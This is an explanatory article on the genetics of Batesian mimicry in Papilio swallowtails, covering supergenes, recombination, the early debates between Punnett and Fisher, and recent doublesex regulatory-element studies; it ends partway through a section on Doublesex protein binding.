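# Supergenes and large-effect genes in butterfly mimicry, and what they say about abrupt origins of deception

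## What is a mimicry polymorphism, and what is a supergene?

*Papilio polytes* is a swallowtail butterfly common throughout South-East Asia. Males within a population all look alike, with a line of white spots across black hindwings, but females come in four patterns. The *cyrus* pattern looks like the male. The other three, *polytes*, *theseus* and *romulus*, look like toxic swallowtails of the genus *Pachliopta*, although *P. polytes* is itself edible to birds (Zhang, Westerman and colleagues, 2017, *Tracing the origin and evolution of supergene mimicry in butterflies*). Females with different patterns fly in the same places and mate with the same males, and even sisters can differ, yet intermediate patterns are essentially absent.

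Biologists call each of these coexisting forms a morph, and the coexistence of several morphs in one population a polymorphism. It is a mimicry polymorphism if some or all of the morphs resemble other species. Resembling a *Pachliopta* closely takes many coordinated changes: the pale patches and stripes of the forewing, the size and colour of the spots along the hindwing margin, and, in one race of *P. polytes*, a tail on the hindwing. Yet a single region of one chromosome determines which full set of these traits a female develops. Butterfly mimicry is therefore a good case for studying whether a coordinated deception can arise in one step, a question people also ask about artificial neural networks.

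### Deceptive and honest resemblance

The naturalist Henry Walter Bates noticed in the Amazon that unrelated butterflies in the same district often share a wing pattern, and in the 1860s he proposed that harmless species had come to resemble noxious ones. This is called Batesian mimicry, and the noxious species is called the model. Gross (2006), in *Jack-of-All-Trades “Supergene” Controls Butterfly Wing Pattern Diversity*, explains why only the mimic benefits. A predator that eats a model learns to avoid everything with that pattern, but if it then eats a mimic, it is likely to stop avoiding the pattern until it meets another model, so each mimic slightly weakens the warning it depends on.

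In Müllerian mimicry, distasteful species resemble one another. Their shared appearance is a true warning, and each species benefits when birds learn to avoid the others. *Heliconius numata*, a tropical American butterfly with several morphs, is distasteful and mainly a Müllerian mimic. Its resemblance to other distasteful butterflies is therefore not deception in the strict sense, though Charlesworth (2015), in *The status of supergenes in the 21st century*, allows that some Batesian mimicry may help maintain its morphs.

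Batesian mimicry protects best when the mimic is rare relative to its model, because predators then meet the pattern mainly on butterflies that taste bad. As one mimetic morph becomes common, its protection weakens and females that resemble a different model survive better, so selection can keep several mimetic morphs in one species.

The male-like females persist partly because mimicry has a drawback. Charlesworth points out that mimics, like their models, tend to be more conspicuous than the ordinary morph. If the disguise stops working, a conspicuous female is worse off than a drab one. It is less certain why *P. polytes* males are not mimetic. *Temporal dynamics of the mimetic allele frequency at the doublesex locus*, a study of the related *Papilio memnon*, attributes female-limited mimicry to heavier predation on females, and adds that mate choice and contests between males may keep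 male colours from changing.

### From a chromosome to a wing pattern

A butterfly carries its chromosomes in pairs, one of each pair from each parent (the sex chromosomes are a partial exception). A gene is a stretch of chromosome that cells use as a template, usually for making a protein. Alleles are alternative versions of a gene, or of a longer region that behaves like a single gene. In *P. polytes*, the region that controls mimicry has a mimetic allele, H, and a non-mimetic allele, h.

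H is dominant to h, so one copy of H is enough to produce the mimetic pattern. According to *Batesian mimicry has evolved with deleterious effects of the pleiotropic gene doublesex*, the mimetic females resemble the common model *Pachliopta aristolochiae*. A female with HH or Hh develops that pattern, and a female with hh looks like the male. If an Hh male mates with an hh female, about half of the daughters are mimics. The sons look the same whether or not they carry H, but those that carry it can father mimetic daughters.

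Cells all over the wing contain the same genes, and the wing's pattern depends on which genes are active in which cells, and when, as the wing develops. A transcription factor is a protein that binds DNA and turns other genes up or down. One transcription factor can act on many genes, so a change in where it is present can alter stripes, patches and marginal spots together. The mimicry region of *P. polytes* includes *doublesex*, a gene for a transcription factor whose older role is to direct sexual development.

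A cis-regulatory element is a stretch of DNA near a gene where transcription factors bind to control when, where and how strongly the gene is active. A mutation in such an element can make the gene active in a new part of the wing, or at a new time in the pupa, without changing the protein or its other functions in the body. This matters for essential genes like *doublesex*.

### Why good combinations fall apart

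Suppose the wing pattern depended on two genes, one for the forewing and one for the hindwing. Allele A gives the forewing of the model and a gives the ordinary forewing; B gives the hindwing of the model and b gives the ordinary hindwing. The combinations AB, a full mimic, and ab, a full non-mimic, both work. A butterfly with Ab or aB has one wing pair of each kind. It is easier to see than an ordinary female, and birds are less likely to mistake it for a distasteful species than they are a full mimic. *Unravelling the genes forming the wing pattern supergene*, a study of *H. numata*, describes the general problem that interbreeding between morphs should shuffle alleles that work well together and leave poorly adapted intermediates.

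The shuffling happens through recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes when eggs or sperm form. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which is called linkage. The recombination rate r measures how tightly two genes are linked. It is the proportion of eggs or sperm that carry a new combination of the two genes' variants. For genes very close together, r is near zero. Genes on different chromosomes are unlinked and have an r of 0.5, because each chromosome pair separates independently.

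If a father has AB on one chromosome and ab on its partner, a share r of his sperm carry a mixed set, half of them Ab and half aB. The remaining 1 − r carry a complete set, half of them AB and half ab. The parent in this example has to be the father because female butterflies do not exchange segments between paired chromosomes, so a mother breaks up a combination only when its genes sit on different chromosomes.

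| Recombination rate r | AB | ab | Ab | aB | Mismatched in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unlinked) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

If his mates all carry two ab chromosomes, and A and B are dominant, the table also gives the proportions of his daughters with each wing pattern. At r = 0.1, of every thousand daughters, 450 are full mimics, 450 are full non-mimics and 100 have mixed patterns.

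The loss to the whole population is smaller, because recombination in a father with two AB chromosomes, or two ab chromosomes, produces no mismatched sperm. If 30% of chromosomes carry AB and the rest carry ab, random mating gives 42% of fathers one of each, and at r = 0.1, 4.2% of all sperm are mismatched. But this loss recurs every generation. Without selection against mismatched combinations, the association between A and B would halve in about 14 generations at r = 0.1, even though only males recombine. For unlinked genes, it would halve in one generation.

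### What an inversion does

An inversion is a chromosome segment turned end to end. One would arise if the chromosome with AB broke on either side of the pair of genes and the piece between the breaks rejoined the wrong way round. In a father with this chromosome and an ordinary ab partner, the two chromosomes' sequences run in opposite directions along that stretch and can line up only by forming a loop. *Supergene origin and maintenance in Atlantic cod* explains that a single exchange, or crossover, inside the loop yields chromosomes with some parts duplicated and others missing. Embryos that receive such a chromosome generally die, so the mixed sets that a single crossover would have made don't appear in adults.

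Genes can still move between an inverted chromosome and an ordinary one in two ways, as Gutiérrez-Valencia, Hughes and colleagues (2020) note in *The genomic architecture and evolutionary fates of supergenes*. Two crossovers inside the same loop can move one gene across and leave the chromosome whole. Gene conversion can also move a gene, by overwriting a short piece of one chromosome with the matching piece of its partner. Both are usually rare. If together they separated A from B in one sperm in a thousand (a figure chosen only for illustration), the mixtures among a thousand daughters would fall from 100 to about one. In fathers with two inverted chromosomes or two ordinary ones, recombination happens as usual but does no harm, because both chromosomes carry the same set.

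This protection can mean fewer surviving offspring. Berdan, Flatt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Genomic architecture of supergenes* that the unbalanced eggs or sperm put individuals with one chromosome of each kind at a disadvantage. If crossovers are as frequent as r = 0.1 implies, a father could lose about a tenth of his offspring as embryos, which is hardly better than having a tenth of his daughters in mixed patterns. The loss is small where the inverted stretch is short, since few crossovers fall inside it, or where the two chromosomes fail to pair there. The inversion around *doublesex* in *P. polytes* is short, about 130,000 DNA letters.

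A set of genes can also stay together without an inversion. The genes may lie side by side from the start, or sit in a part of the chromosome where crossovers are already rare. In some species, one version of the region contains a long piece of DNA that the other lacks, so that piece has nothing to pair with. *Papilio memnon* has a mimetic allele in the same region as *P. polytes* but without an inversion, and Berdan and colleagues report that its alleles still stay strongly associated along the region. Finding an inversion in a mimicry region does not by itself show that it is there because it suppresses recombination.

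### Two definitions of a supergene

The older definition of a supergene follows from the problem of the two genes. Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues describe a classic supergene as a region with several closely linked genes, protected from recombination, so that parents pass on one complete set of alleles or the other. A mimicry supergene might contain one gene for the forewing, another for the hindwing and a third for the tail. To a breeder, these would look like a single gene with unusually wide effects.

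Sequencing made that definition seem too narrow, because some regions where geneticists had expected a cluster of pattern genes seemed to contain only one gene that affected the pattern. Thompson and Jiggins proposed a broader definition in 2014, which Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues quote and adopt. It requires "multiple linked functional genetic elements" that together switch between distinct, complex forms, in a polymorphism that persists within a local population. The elements may be separate genes or several cis-regulatory elements of one gene.

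The broader definition keeps what was useful in the older one, because two regulatory elements can depend on each other just as two genes can, and a crossover between them can then separate a working pair. A region where five regulatory changes act through *doublesex* alone would meet the broader definition but not the older one. A region where a single DNA change produced the whole effect on the wing would meet neither, however dramatic that effect. Recent work on mimetic butterflies has mostly used the broader definition.

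### Three things that "one gene does it" can mean

Reports that a single gene controls mimicry are common, but they conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a single chromosome region distinguishes the morphs living today, that removing one element abolishes the mimetic pattern, and that one mutation created the pattern.

Crosses and genome comparisons are good tests of whether one region distinguishes the morphs, but they can detect only genetic differences that still vary. Suppose that a mimetic pattern needed three mutations, one in the switch gene, whose alleles determine which morph develops, and two in modifiers on other chromosomes. Modifiers are genes elsewhere that change the pattern produced by a switch allele, with little or no effect on other morphs. Modifier mutations that improve the mimics without affecting other females can spread until every butterfly in the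 species carries them. If an Hh male then mates with an hh female, half of the daughters are mimics, just as they would be if a single mutation had produced the pattern. Charlesworth makes this point about the *Papilio* results, cautioning that inheritance as a single locus, or place on a chromosome, does not mean that only one gene took part in the evolution of mimicry. The region itself may also contain several mutations, which a cross cannot distinguish from a single mutation if no recombination occurs between them.

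Disabling a gene or deleting a piece of DNA can show whether it is necessary for a colour pattern. Sheikh, Doellman and colleagues (2025), in *A shared gene but distinct dynamics regulate mimicry polymorphisms*, reduced the activity of *doublesex* in several *Papilio* species, and females then developed male-like colour patterns. This is strong evidence that the gene is necessary, but weaker evidence about how the pattern evolved, because a necessary element may not be sufficient by itself. VanKuren, Sheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Functional genetic elements of a butterfly mimicry supergene*, studied *Papilio alphenor*, a Philippine butterfly that taxonomists used to count as part of *P. polytes*. They deleted regulatory elements found only in the mimetic allele, targeting one at a time. Deleting any one of four elements produced females with patches of non-mimetic pattern, and the changes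 affected every part of the mimetic design. All four elements are therefore necessary, though testing only one could have suggested that it produces the mimetic pattern by itself.

The claim that one mutation created the pattern is about the past, and it has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a single mutation turned an ordinary female into something close to today's mimic. In the weak form, the mutation produced a rough likeness, just good enough to deter some predators some of the time, and later mutations improved it. With either history, the pattern could map to one region in crosses and disappear when an experimenter disables one element, so neither result is evidence for a one-mutation origin. That evidence has to come from the order in which the differences between the alleles arose, from relatives that have only some of those differences, or, best of all, from putting a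 single change into the ancestral allele and examining the resulting wing.

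## How did geneticists explain the switch before they could sequence it?

John Fryer spent most of two years breeding *P. polytes* in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Females there have three morphs: the male-like *cyrus*, the mimetic *polytes*, and *romulus*, which resembles *Pachliopta hector*. He found simple rules for predicting which daughters would be mimics, and geneticists argued for decades about what that simplicity implied about the origin of mimicry. They could cross butterflies and count daughters but could not sequence DNA, so each theory amounted to a prediction about what the mimicry region contained.

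### Punnett's case for a single stroke

Punnett's *Mimicry in Butterflies* (1915) describes one of Fryer's experiments in detail. It began with two wild *romulus* females whose mates were unknown. The first had 7 *romulus* and 10 *cyrus* daughters, close to 1:1. The second had 26 *romulus* and 7 *cyrus*, close to 3:1. A single dominant factor explains both families if each mother had one copy and only the second mother's mate also had one.

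Fryer then mated a son of the second female with a *cyrus* daughter of the first. All 12 of their daughters were *romulus*, so the son probably had two copies of the mimetic factor (today's H allele), and all his offspring had one. Fryer picked two pairs of those offspring at random. One pair produced 6 *romulus* daughters and 1 *cyrus*, and the other produced 10 *romulus* and 2 *cyrus*. The numbers are small but roughly fit the expected 3:1 ratio, and Fryer never bred an intermediate female. He also inferred a second factor that turns *polytes* into *romulus* and has no visible effect in a *cyrus* female.

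Punnett thought the missing intermediates were decisive evidence against gradual evolution of the mimetic pattern. If natural selection had built the pattern from many slight changes, he argued, interbreeding mimics with male-like females should separate some of those changes and bring back at least a few intermediates. He pointed to sweet peas, where growers had seen the dwarf "Cupid" variety appear suddenly from normal plants. In crosses, Cupid and normal plants differ by one factor, just as *romulus* and *cyrus* do. Punnett concluded that the mimetic patterns had also appeared suddenly and complete, and that selection could at most have preserved them. In today's terms, he predicted that a single mutation separates H from h and would be enough to turn a male-like female into a modern mimic.

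His second argument, about predators, has held up better. A slight change towards the model's pattern is useless if no bird mistakes the butterfly for the model. The first change must therefore have been big enough to make birds sometimes confuse the two, whatever changes followed.

Punnett even doubted that selection for mimicry was acting in Ceylon. Of the females that Fryer reared from wild caterpillars, 49 were mimetic and 40 male-like. Punnett calculated that if mimics had a steady advantage of only 2%, male-like females would have fallen from about half to about one in 40 since naturalists first described the species in 1758. Old collectors' reports showed no such decline. But his calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same however common mimics become. A mimic's protection weakens as mimics multiply, so selection can keep the mixture steady for a very long time, and the lack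 of a decline is not evidence against selection.

Biologists on both sides took the crosses themselves seriously. *Referee's report by William Bateson* and *Referee's report by Edward Bagnall Poulton*, both from 1913, recommend that the Royal Society publish Fryer's paper in full. Bateson had inspired the school that believed in sudden change, and Poulton was the gradualist whom Punnett later criticised by name.

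### Fisher's answer: a simple switch, a long history

Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, took up the dispute in *On Some Objections to Mimicry Theory; Statistical and Genetic* (1927) and returned to it in 1930. He did not dispute Fryer's ratios, but he objected that they describe how the switch works now and give little evidence of what it did when it first appeared. Charlesworth quotes Fisher's remark that the contrast a factor controls "may be quite unlike that which it determined at its first appearance".

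Sex is a familiar comparison. In many animals, a single chromosomal difference determines whether an embryo develops as male or female, but nobody infers that one mutation created all the differences between males and females.

For a mimic, Fisher's history would begin with a mutation at the switch that gives females a crude resemblance to a distasteful species. Later, a modifier arises on another chromosome and improves the likeness in females that have the mimetic allele. Male-like females look the same with or without the modifier, so it does them no harm and can spread through the whole population. More modifiers follow. In the end only the switch still varies, and every daughter is either a good mimic or not a mimic at all, which is what Fryer saw. Punnett had accepted a gene of this kind, since Fryer's second factor was supposed to alter mimetic females and leave *cyrus* females unchanged.

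Fisher's theory therefore predicts a small difference at the switch and many contributing genes scattered across the genome. If a breeder moved the switch into a population that never had the modifiers, the resemblance should get worse.

Fisher's account of the first step was weaker. Turner (1984), in *Mimicry*, reports that Fisher expected mimicry to build up from many genes of very small effect. But some patterns between a drab pattern and a model's warning pattern have lost the benefits of drabness and do not yet fool a predator, so small steps would have to cross that range against selection. In 1927, A.J. Nicholson proposed a compromise in which one mutation of fairly large effect produces a poor but useful resemblance, and modifiers then refine it. This keeps Punnett's point about predators but drops his claim that the first mimic was already complete.

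### Goldschmidt's shared pathways

In 1945, the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt proposed an explanation for how one mutation could change so much of a wing in a useful direction. Butterflies inherit much of their wing development from common ancestors, so a mimic and its model may be able to build similar patterns through the same developmental pathways. A mutation in the mimic could redirect development into a pathway that already existed, changing the stripes, patches and spots together rather than one at a time. If this explanation is right, comparing the DNA of mimic and model should show that both use the same genes and that a single mutation caused the whole change in the mimic.

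Goldschmidt believed that the resulting mimicry would be excellent at once. Turner rejects that but keeps part of the mechanism, illustrating it with the domestic silkworm. The caterpillar is normally plain white, but combining four known mutations gives it a brown ground colour, eye spots and fine markings, making it look like a small snake. Plain white silkworms still perform a display that would suit a snake mimic, so Turner infers that their wild ancestor was one. The mutations seem to reactivate parts of a pattern that selection had already refined. A coordinated pattern can reappear after very few mutations, even though it took many to evolve.

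The explanation works best for close relatives. Turner notes that snakes and caterpillars can hardly share many of the pathways that make their markings. Even *Heliconius melpomene* and *Heliconius erato*, two distasteful species of the same genus with very similar wings, seem to use corresponding genes for some parts of the pattern and different genes for others.

### What happened when populations were mixed

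Cyril Clarke and Philip Sheppard of the University of Liverpool bred several *Papilio* species from the 1950s to the 1970s. Their crosses between distant populations tested Fisher's prediction. *Papilio dardanus*, an African swallowtail with an unusually large number of female morphs, suited these experiments well. A single region, also labelled H, controls its morphs, with a separate allele for each (Timmermans 2017).

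Such a test puts a mimetic allele among unfamiliar genes. In the first cross between two populations, half of a daughter's chromosomes come from the mimetic population. If a breeder keeps mating carriers of the allele back to the other population, that share falls on average to a quarter, then an eighth. If the allele makes the whole pattern by itself, daughters that carry it should remain good mimics.

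Turner describes three *P. dardanus* morphs, each of which resembles a different butterfly of the distasteful genus *Amauris*. When Clarke and Sheppard crossed them into populations that lacked these morphs, all three alleles produced the same pattern. The differences that match each morph to its own model therefore depend on genes elsewhere in the genome. This is hard to reconcile with Punnett's view that a single mutation produced the complete mimic, or with Goldschmidt's view that the first mimic was already a close match.

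Dominance also broke down in crosses between populations. Within a population, a female with two different alleles usually looks like one morph or the other, but in these crosses such females were often intermediate. Clarke and Sheppard (1960), in *The evolution of dominance under disruptive selection*, explained this by selection against intermediates. Where two morphs live together, females with both alleles are common, and any modifier that makes them match one model closely will save some of them from birds. Selection can't favor such modifiers where the two alleles don't occur together. If an allele were dominant purely because of its own chemistry, it should have stayed dominant when crossed into a new population.

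Other modifiers adjust mimics to local models. In Ethiopia, *P. dardanus* has both mimetic females and yellow, male-like ones. The models have no tails on their hindwings, and Clarke and Sheppard found genes in this population that shorten the tails of only the mimetic females. In *P. polytes*, they found genes that lengthen the tails of mimics, whose model is tailed. In both species, they also found modifiers that match a mimic's colour pattern to geographical variation in its model.

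These results show that modifiers exist, but not how good the first mimic was. Turner finds clearer evidence for Nicholson's two stages in *Papilio polyxenes*, a black North American swallowtail that resembles the distasteful *Battus philenor*. Crosses with yellow relatives showed that one gene accounts for most of the change from yellow to black, and several others refine the yellow spots. Another relative, *Papilio brevicauda*, has the black mutation without the refinements and is not a mimic. This supports a large change followed by smaller ones, but leaves open whether the black colour first spread because it deceived birds.

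### Rare mixtures in Papilio memnon

Modifiers scattered over the genome could not explain everything Clarke and Sheppard found. In *Papilio memnon*, an Asian swallowtail, the morphs differ in the presence of tails, the patterns of the forewing and hindwing, the colour of a triangle at the base of the forewing, and the colour of the abdomen. In almost every family, offspring inherited the five traits as a set, but rare butterflies combined traits of two mimics, as Brian Charlesworth explains in the Royal Society's *Classic studies on mimicry in butterflies* (2015).

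Clarke and Sheppard proposed that the region contained five or more genes, packed so closely that crossovers between them were very rare. A crossover between two mimetic alleles could produce a butterfly with mixed features, such as the tail of one morph and the abdomen colour of another. These butterflies are poor mimics, so birds would soon eat them. If this supergene hypothesis was right, the DNA would contain a row of separate pattern genes, each with its own version in each morph.

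The evidence for separate genes fell short of proof. Few butterflies with mixed traits were available, and a new mutation could also have produced them. Even a true crossover could have separated two regulatory elements of one gene rather than two genes. In *P. dardanus* and *P. polytes*, Turner says, linkage was too tight for breeders to identify any separate parts. For example, if a crossover occurs once in a thousand sperm, a hundred suitable daughters have only about a 10% chance of including a recombinant.

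### Why the genes were probably neighbours already

If a supergene contains several genes, geneticists have to explain why they lie together. One early suggestion was that the genes began on different chromosomes and selection favoured rearrangements that brought them together. In 1975, Deborah and Brian Charlesworth tested this reasoning with a mathematical model of what happens to a second mutation after a first has divided a population into mimics and non-mimics.

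Let p be the share of butterflies that are mimics. The second mutation, B, makes mimics more convincing and raises their fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) by t. In non-mimics, B only makes the butterfly more conspicuous and lowers its fitness by u. If B is on a different chromosome from the switch, recombination keeps shuffling its copies between the two groups, so a share p of them are in mimics and 1 − p in non-mimics. The average effect of B on fitness is then pt − (1 − p)u, and B spreads only if pt > (1 − p)u.

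Suppose a fraction p = 0.2 of the copies of B are in mimics, where B gives a benefit of t = 0.1, and the rest are in non-mimics, where it does harm of u = 0.05. The gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the loss is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so B declines even though it helps a mimic twice as much as it harms a non-mimic. To spread at this value of p, B would have to help a mimic more than four times as much as it harms a non-mimic.

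The inequality simplifies the Charlesworths' model. For instance, it ignores that mimicry becomes less useful as mimics become more common. But it agrees with Charlesworth's verbal description of the result, in which an unlinked mutation can invade only if the benefit of better mimicry outweighs the harm from extra conspicuousness, and the recombination rate between the two genes also affects whether it invades.

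If B arises on a chromosome that already has the mimetic allele, its spread depends on r, the recombination rate between the two. When r is zero, B is found only in mimics and gains the full 10% each generation. When r is higher, some copies move to non-mimetic chromosomes and do harm there. The figures below come from a simple calculation with the same p, t and u, which assumes that each butterfly has one set of chromosomes and that p stays at 0.2.

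| Recombination rate r | Change in the number of copies of B per generation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +10% |
| 0.01 | +9.1% |
| 0.1 | +2.9% |
| 0.2 | none |
| 0.5 (unlinked) | −1.6% |

The unlinked loss is slightly below the 2% that the inequality gives, because one generation of recombination does not spread the copies completely. When an unlinked B would fail, as here, a linked B spreads in this calculation if

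r < tu / [(1 + t)(1 − p)u − (1 − u)pt].

For the figures above, the limit is 0.2. If B helped mimics by only 2%, the limit would fall to about 0.03, so small improvements need much closer linkage than large ones. In real butterflies, only males recombine and often only females show the pattern, but these two differences roughly cancel out.

Close linkage does not guarantee that B will spread. With these figures, four out of five new copies of B would arise on a non-mimetic chromosome, where B is harmful. Tight linkage makes it less likely that a crossover will move B onto a mimetic chromosome before it disappears.

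The model also explains why selection could not easily have gathered the genes from different chromosomes. A rearrangement that joined B to the switch would be useful only while both genes still varied in the population. Turner reports that an unlinked B either fails to spread or is so beneficial that it spreads to every butterfly, along with the first mimicry mutation. The second outcome occurs because mimics become more common as they improve, and each increase in p makes B more beneficial. Neither outcome leaves the lasting variation that would make a rearrangement useful.

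In *P. dardanus*, for example, unlinked genes control mimicry and the loss of tails. Turner says both traits have spread to all females in most of sub-Saharan Africa. In Ethiopia, only 20–40% of females are mimics, and the allele for taillessness has not spread. By the inequality, its advantage would have to be one and a half to four times its disadvantage for it to spread. Modifiers that shorten tails only in Ethiopian mimics don't have this disadvantage, and they did become established.

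Turner called this process a sieve. Mutations that would improve a mimic can arise anywhere in the genome, but if they harm non-mimics, the ones that survive are mostly those that arose close to the switch. A supergene then forms as mutations accumulate one at a time around the first. He compared this with the evolution of dark moths in industrial areas, an example of what geneticists call Haldane's sieve. Dominant and recessive mutations for dark wings both occur, but the dominant ones spread faster because one copy is enough to darken the wings, so most successful dark forms are dominant.

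Turner argues that the right genes are rarely neighbours by chance, which is why so few butterflies have a spectacular range of mimetic morphs. He admits that many people will find the coincidence suspiciously convenient, but biologists notice the species in which it happened. *H. melpomene* and *H. erato* provide some support. Neither maintains several morphs within a population, so neither has had prolonged selection for linkage. Of 42 chromosomes counted across the two species, six carry more than one pattern gene, close to the five to six expected from random scatter. Pattern genes can therefore be neighbours by chance, although this does not show that they were in any particular *Papilio*.

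Selection may still have tightened the linkage afterwards. Once two nearby mutations both vary in a population, an inversion that keeps them together has an advantage and could spread. But it would preserve a combination that linkage had already allowed to form. The most plausible order is therefore linkage first, then the second mutation, and then, in some species, stronger suppression of recombination.

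The sieve applies only to mutations that harm non-mimics. If u is zero, pt is always greater than (1 − p)u, and a modifier on any chromosome can spread, as Fisher supposed. Crosses within one population cannot always distinguish a gene linked to the mimicry region from an unlinked modifier that acts only in mimics. Charlesworth notes that in one race of *P. polytes* the tail is inherited with the mimicry region, as if a gene for it were there. Turner says this species has no tail gene linked to its colour genes. Both can be right if the tail genes lie elsewhere and act only in females with the mimetic allele.

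Sequencing could distinguish a supergene made of several pattern genes from a single switch gene. A supergene should also contain unrelated genes that happen to lie between the pattern genes, and the morphs should differ in their versions of those genes too. Charlesworth points out that sequence diversity would then be high across the whole region, whereas a single-gene switch would show high diversity in that gene and little beyond it. In *P. polytes*, the first sequences showed a peak in diversity only at *doublesex*.

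## How does doublesex switch wing patterns in Papilio polytes?

The gene at that peak, *doublesex*, directs sexual development across insects. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA, then cuts pieces out of the copy. Male and female cells cut the *doublesex* copy differently, producing different versions of the protein that steer the body towards one sex or the other. Because the gene already works differently in the two sexes, it is a plausible switch for a pattern that only females show. Altering it is also risky, because a mutation that improves the wing pattern could disrupt sexual development.

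### How two teams found the region

The team that first traced the switch to *doublesex*, in 2014, bred Philippine butterflies of the species now called *P. alphenor*. They crossed a purely mimetic line with a purely male-like one, then mated the sons, all Hh, with male-like females. Nine families produced 443 daughters, 214 mimetic and 229 male-like, close to the 1:1 ratio expected if a single switch controls the pattern.

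The team then looked for DNA variants that the daughters inherited together with the mimetic pattern. One variant matched the pattern in all 395 daughters for which the test worked. A variant on one side had separated from the pattern in 10 of 424 daughters, and a variant on the other side in 19 of 381. Further variants in between narrowed the search to a stretch of about 300,000 DNA letters, which contains five genes. The crosses could not narrow it further because no daughter had inherited a crossover within it.

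The team sequenced the genomes of 15 mimetic and 15 male-like butterflies to find which of the five genes was the switch. Recombination over many generations should have separated the switch from unrelated variants nearby. Variants in *doublesex* matched the wing pattern perfectly, while those just outside it matched only weakly. The two alleles differed at more than 1,000 positions in the gene, and the neighbouring genes had no consistent differences. But butterflies inherit those differences together, so the comparison could not show which of them change the wing.

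In 2015, a Japanese team identified the same gene by a different method, sequencing an Hh butterfly from a Japanese strain of *P. polytes*. Software that assembles genomes normally merges the two copies of a chromosome into one sequence because they are almost identical. Around *doublesex*, the copies were so different that the software produced two sequences. About 24% of the positions the team compared there differed, against 0.25% across the whole genome. One copy was also inverted, and the inversion's ends were close to those of *doublesex*. No other region outside the sex chromosomes was both as long and as divergent.

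This team also tested what *doublesex* does by knockdown, which reduces a gene's activity without changing its DNA. The researchers injected short RNA molecules into one hindwing of each new pupa and used electric pulses to drive them into the cells. The molecules matched the gene's RNA copies, which caused the cells to destroy those copies and make less of the protein. The untreated hindwing on the other side shows what the pattern would have been.

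The two alleles differ enough that the researchers could target each separately. When they reduced the activity of the mimetic allele in mimetic females, the red spots and central white patch faded, and white markings appeared where male-like females have them. Reducing the activity of the ancestral allele in such females had no visible effect. The mimetic allele therefore produces the mimetic pattern and suppresses the ordinary one. It is barely active in Hh males, which explains why males look the same whether or not they carry it.

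The ancestral allele also slightly affects the female wing. In a later experiment, male-like *P. polytes* females with less *doublesex* activity developed a pale spot that glowed under ultraviolet light, as it does in males. The gene therefore probably already made male and female wings slightly different before mimicry evolved.

The two teams disagreed about when the mimetic allele is most active. The 2014 team found high activity late in the pupal stage, and the Japanese team found it in the first two days. Newer measurements by Sheikh and colleagues support the earlier timing. They report that *doublesex* activity in mimetic *P. alphenor* females peaks two days after the pupa forms, and stays low throughout in males and male-like females. The 2014 team studied the same species, so a species difference cannot explain its result.

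It was also unclear whether differences between the two alleles' proteins mattered. The 2014 team counted 25 amino acid differences, but none in the parts that bind DNA or join two copies of the protein. Female wings make three versions of the protein from each allele, and later knockdowns in *P. polytes* suggest that only the third version from the mimetic allele is necessary for the mimetic pattern. But both alleles make this version, so the result does not show that the mimetic allele needs an altered protein. The alleles differed most clearly in when and how strongly they were active.

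### Six new regulatory elements

VanKuren and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the cis-regulatory elements around *doublesex* in *P. alphenor*. Most of a cell's DNA is packed tightly around proteins, where transcription factors can't easily reach it, but elements in use lie in open stretches. The researchers mapped these stretches by using an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA and tags the cut ends, then sequencing the tagged pieces.

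In early pupal hindwings, the map had 28 open stretches, or elements, within the mimetic allele and 33 within the ancestral one. The researchers searched for the same elements in *P. polytes* and in three related species whose females have only one pattern. Every element in the ancestral allele also occurs in at least two of those three species, so these elements are old. Six elements occur only in the mimetic alleles of *P. alphenor* and *P. polytes*. Five lie in or near *doublesex*, and the sixth is at the start of a neighbouring gene, *U3X*. All six were open in early pupal wings and closed in heads, and almost all had closed in the wing too by the middle of the pupal stage.

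Distant elements can also control a gene, because chromosomes fold, which brings distant stretches together. VanKuren and colleagues mapped this folding and found that each allele lies within a single folded neighbourhood, whose boundaries differ little between the two alleles. Only four elements in this neighbourhood lie outside the inversion. All four were open in every tissue sampled, and equally open in mimetic and male-like females. The regulatory difference between the morphs is therefore probably inside the inversion, which is about 150,000 DNA letters long in this species.

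To test whether the new elements, which only mimics have, do anything, the researchers used CRISPR, in which an enzyme cuts DNA wherever it matches short guide molecules. They injected Hh eggs less than three hours after laying with the enzyme and guides matching the DNA on either side of one element. When a cell repairs the two cuts, it can lose the element between them.

The deletion happens in only some cells of the embryo, and each altered cell passes it on to its descendants, so the adult is a mosaic of altered and unaltered tissue. If the element is necessary for mimicry, a mimetic female will have patches of male-like pattern wherever the wing grew from altered cells. Differences in diet or temperature between butterflies cannot explain the patches, because the mimetic tissue used for comparison is on the same wing.

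Four of the five new elements in or near *doublesex* passed this test. Deleting the element at *U3X* had no visible effect, and the researchers recovered no mosaic females after targeting the remaining one. These negative results are weaker evidence than positive results, since a deletion can miss the wing. The researchers sequenced the whole genomes of three of the mosaic females and confirmed that the cuts had removed the intended element without damaging the rest of the gene.

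Deleting three of the old elements also produced male-like patches. The mimetic allele's new elements therefore work together with elements that *doublesex* had long before, rather than forming a self-contained control unit for mimicry. VanKuren and colleagues say that changes in the old elements may also have contributed.

The new elements may help explain how *doublesex* took on a second role safely. Both alleles direct sexual development equally well, and elements that are closed in the head are unlikely to cause problems there. But *Batesian mimicry has evolved with deleterious effects of the pleiotropic gene doublesex* reports that the mimetic allele reduces the number of eggs, the hatching rate, caterpillar survival and adult lifespan. Nobody has traced these effects to the new elements, and other differences within the inversion could be responsible.

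### A gene that raises its own activity

The researchers next asked which transcription factors act on the new elements. Earlier work in fruit flies suggested the doublesex protein itself as a candidate. More than 230 proteins bind to regulatory elements of the fly's *doublesex* gene, and the doublesex protein binds to more of these elements than any other.

VanKuren and colleagues mapped where the Doublesex protein binds in butterfly wings. They used an antibody that attaches to the protein and guides an enzyme to cut out the nearby DNA for sequencing. They found 10,318 binding sites across the genome, and the strongest were in *doublesex* itself. In early pupal wings of male-like females, the protein bound to five elements of the ancestral allele. In mimetic females, it bound to the same five, 15 other old elements and five of the six new ones. Two of the three strongest binding sequences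 in the mimetic allele are in new elements.

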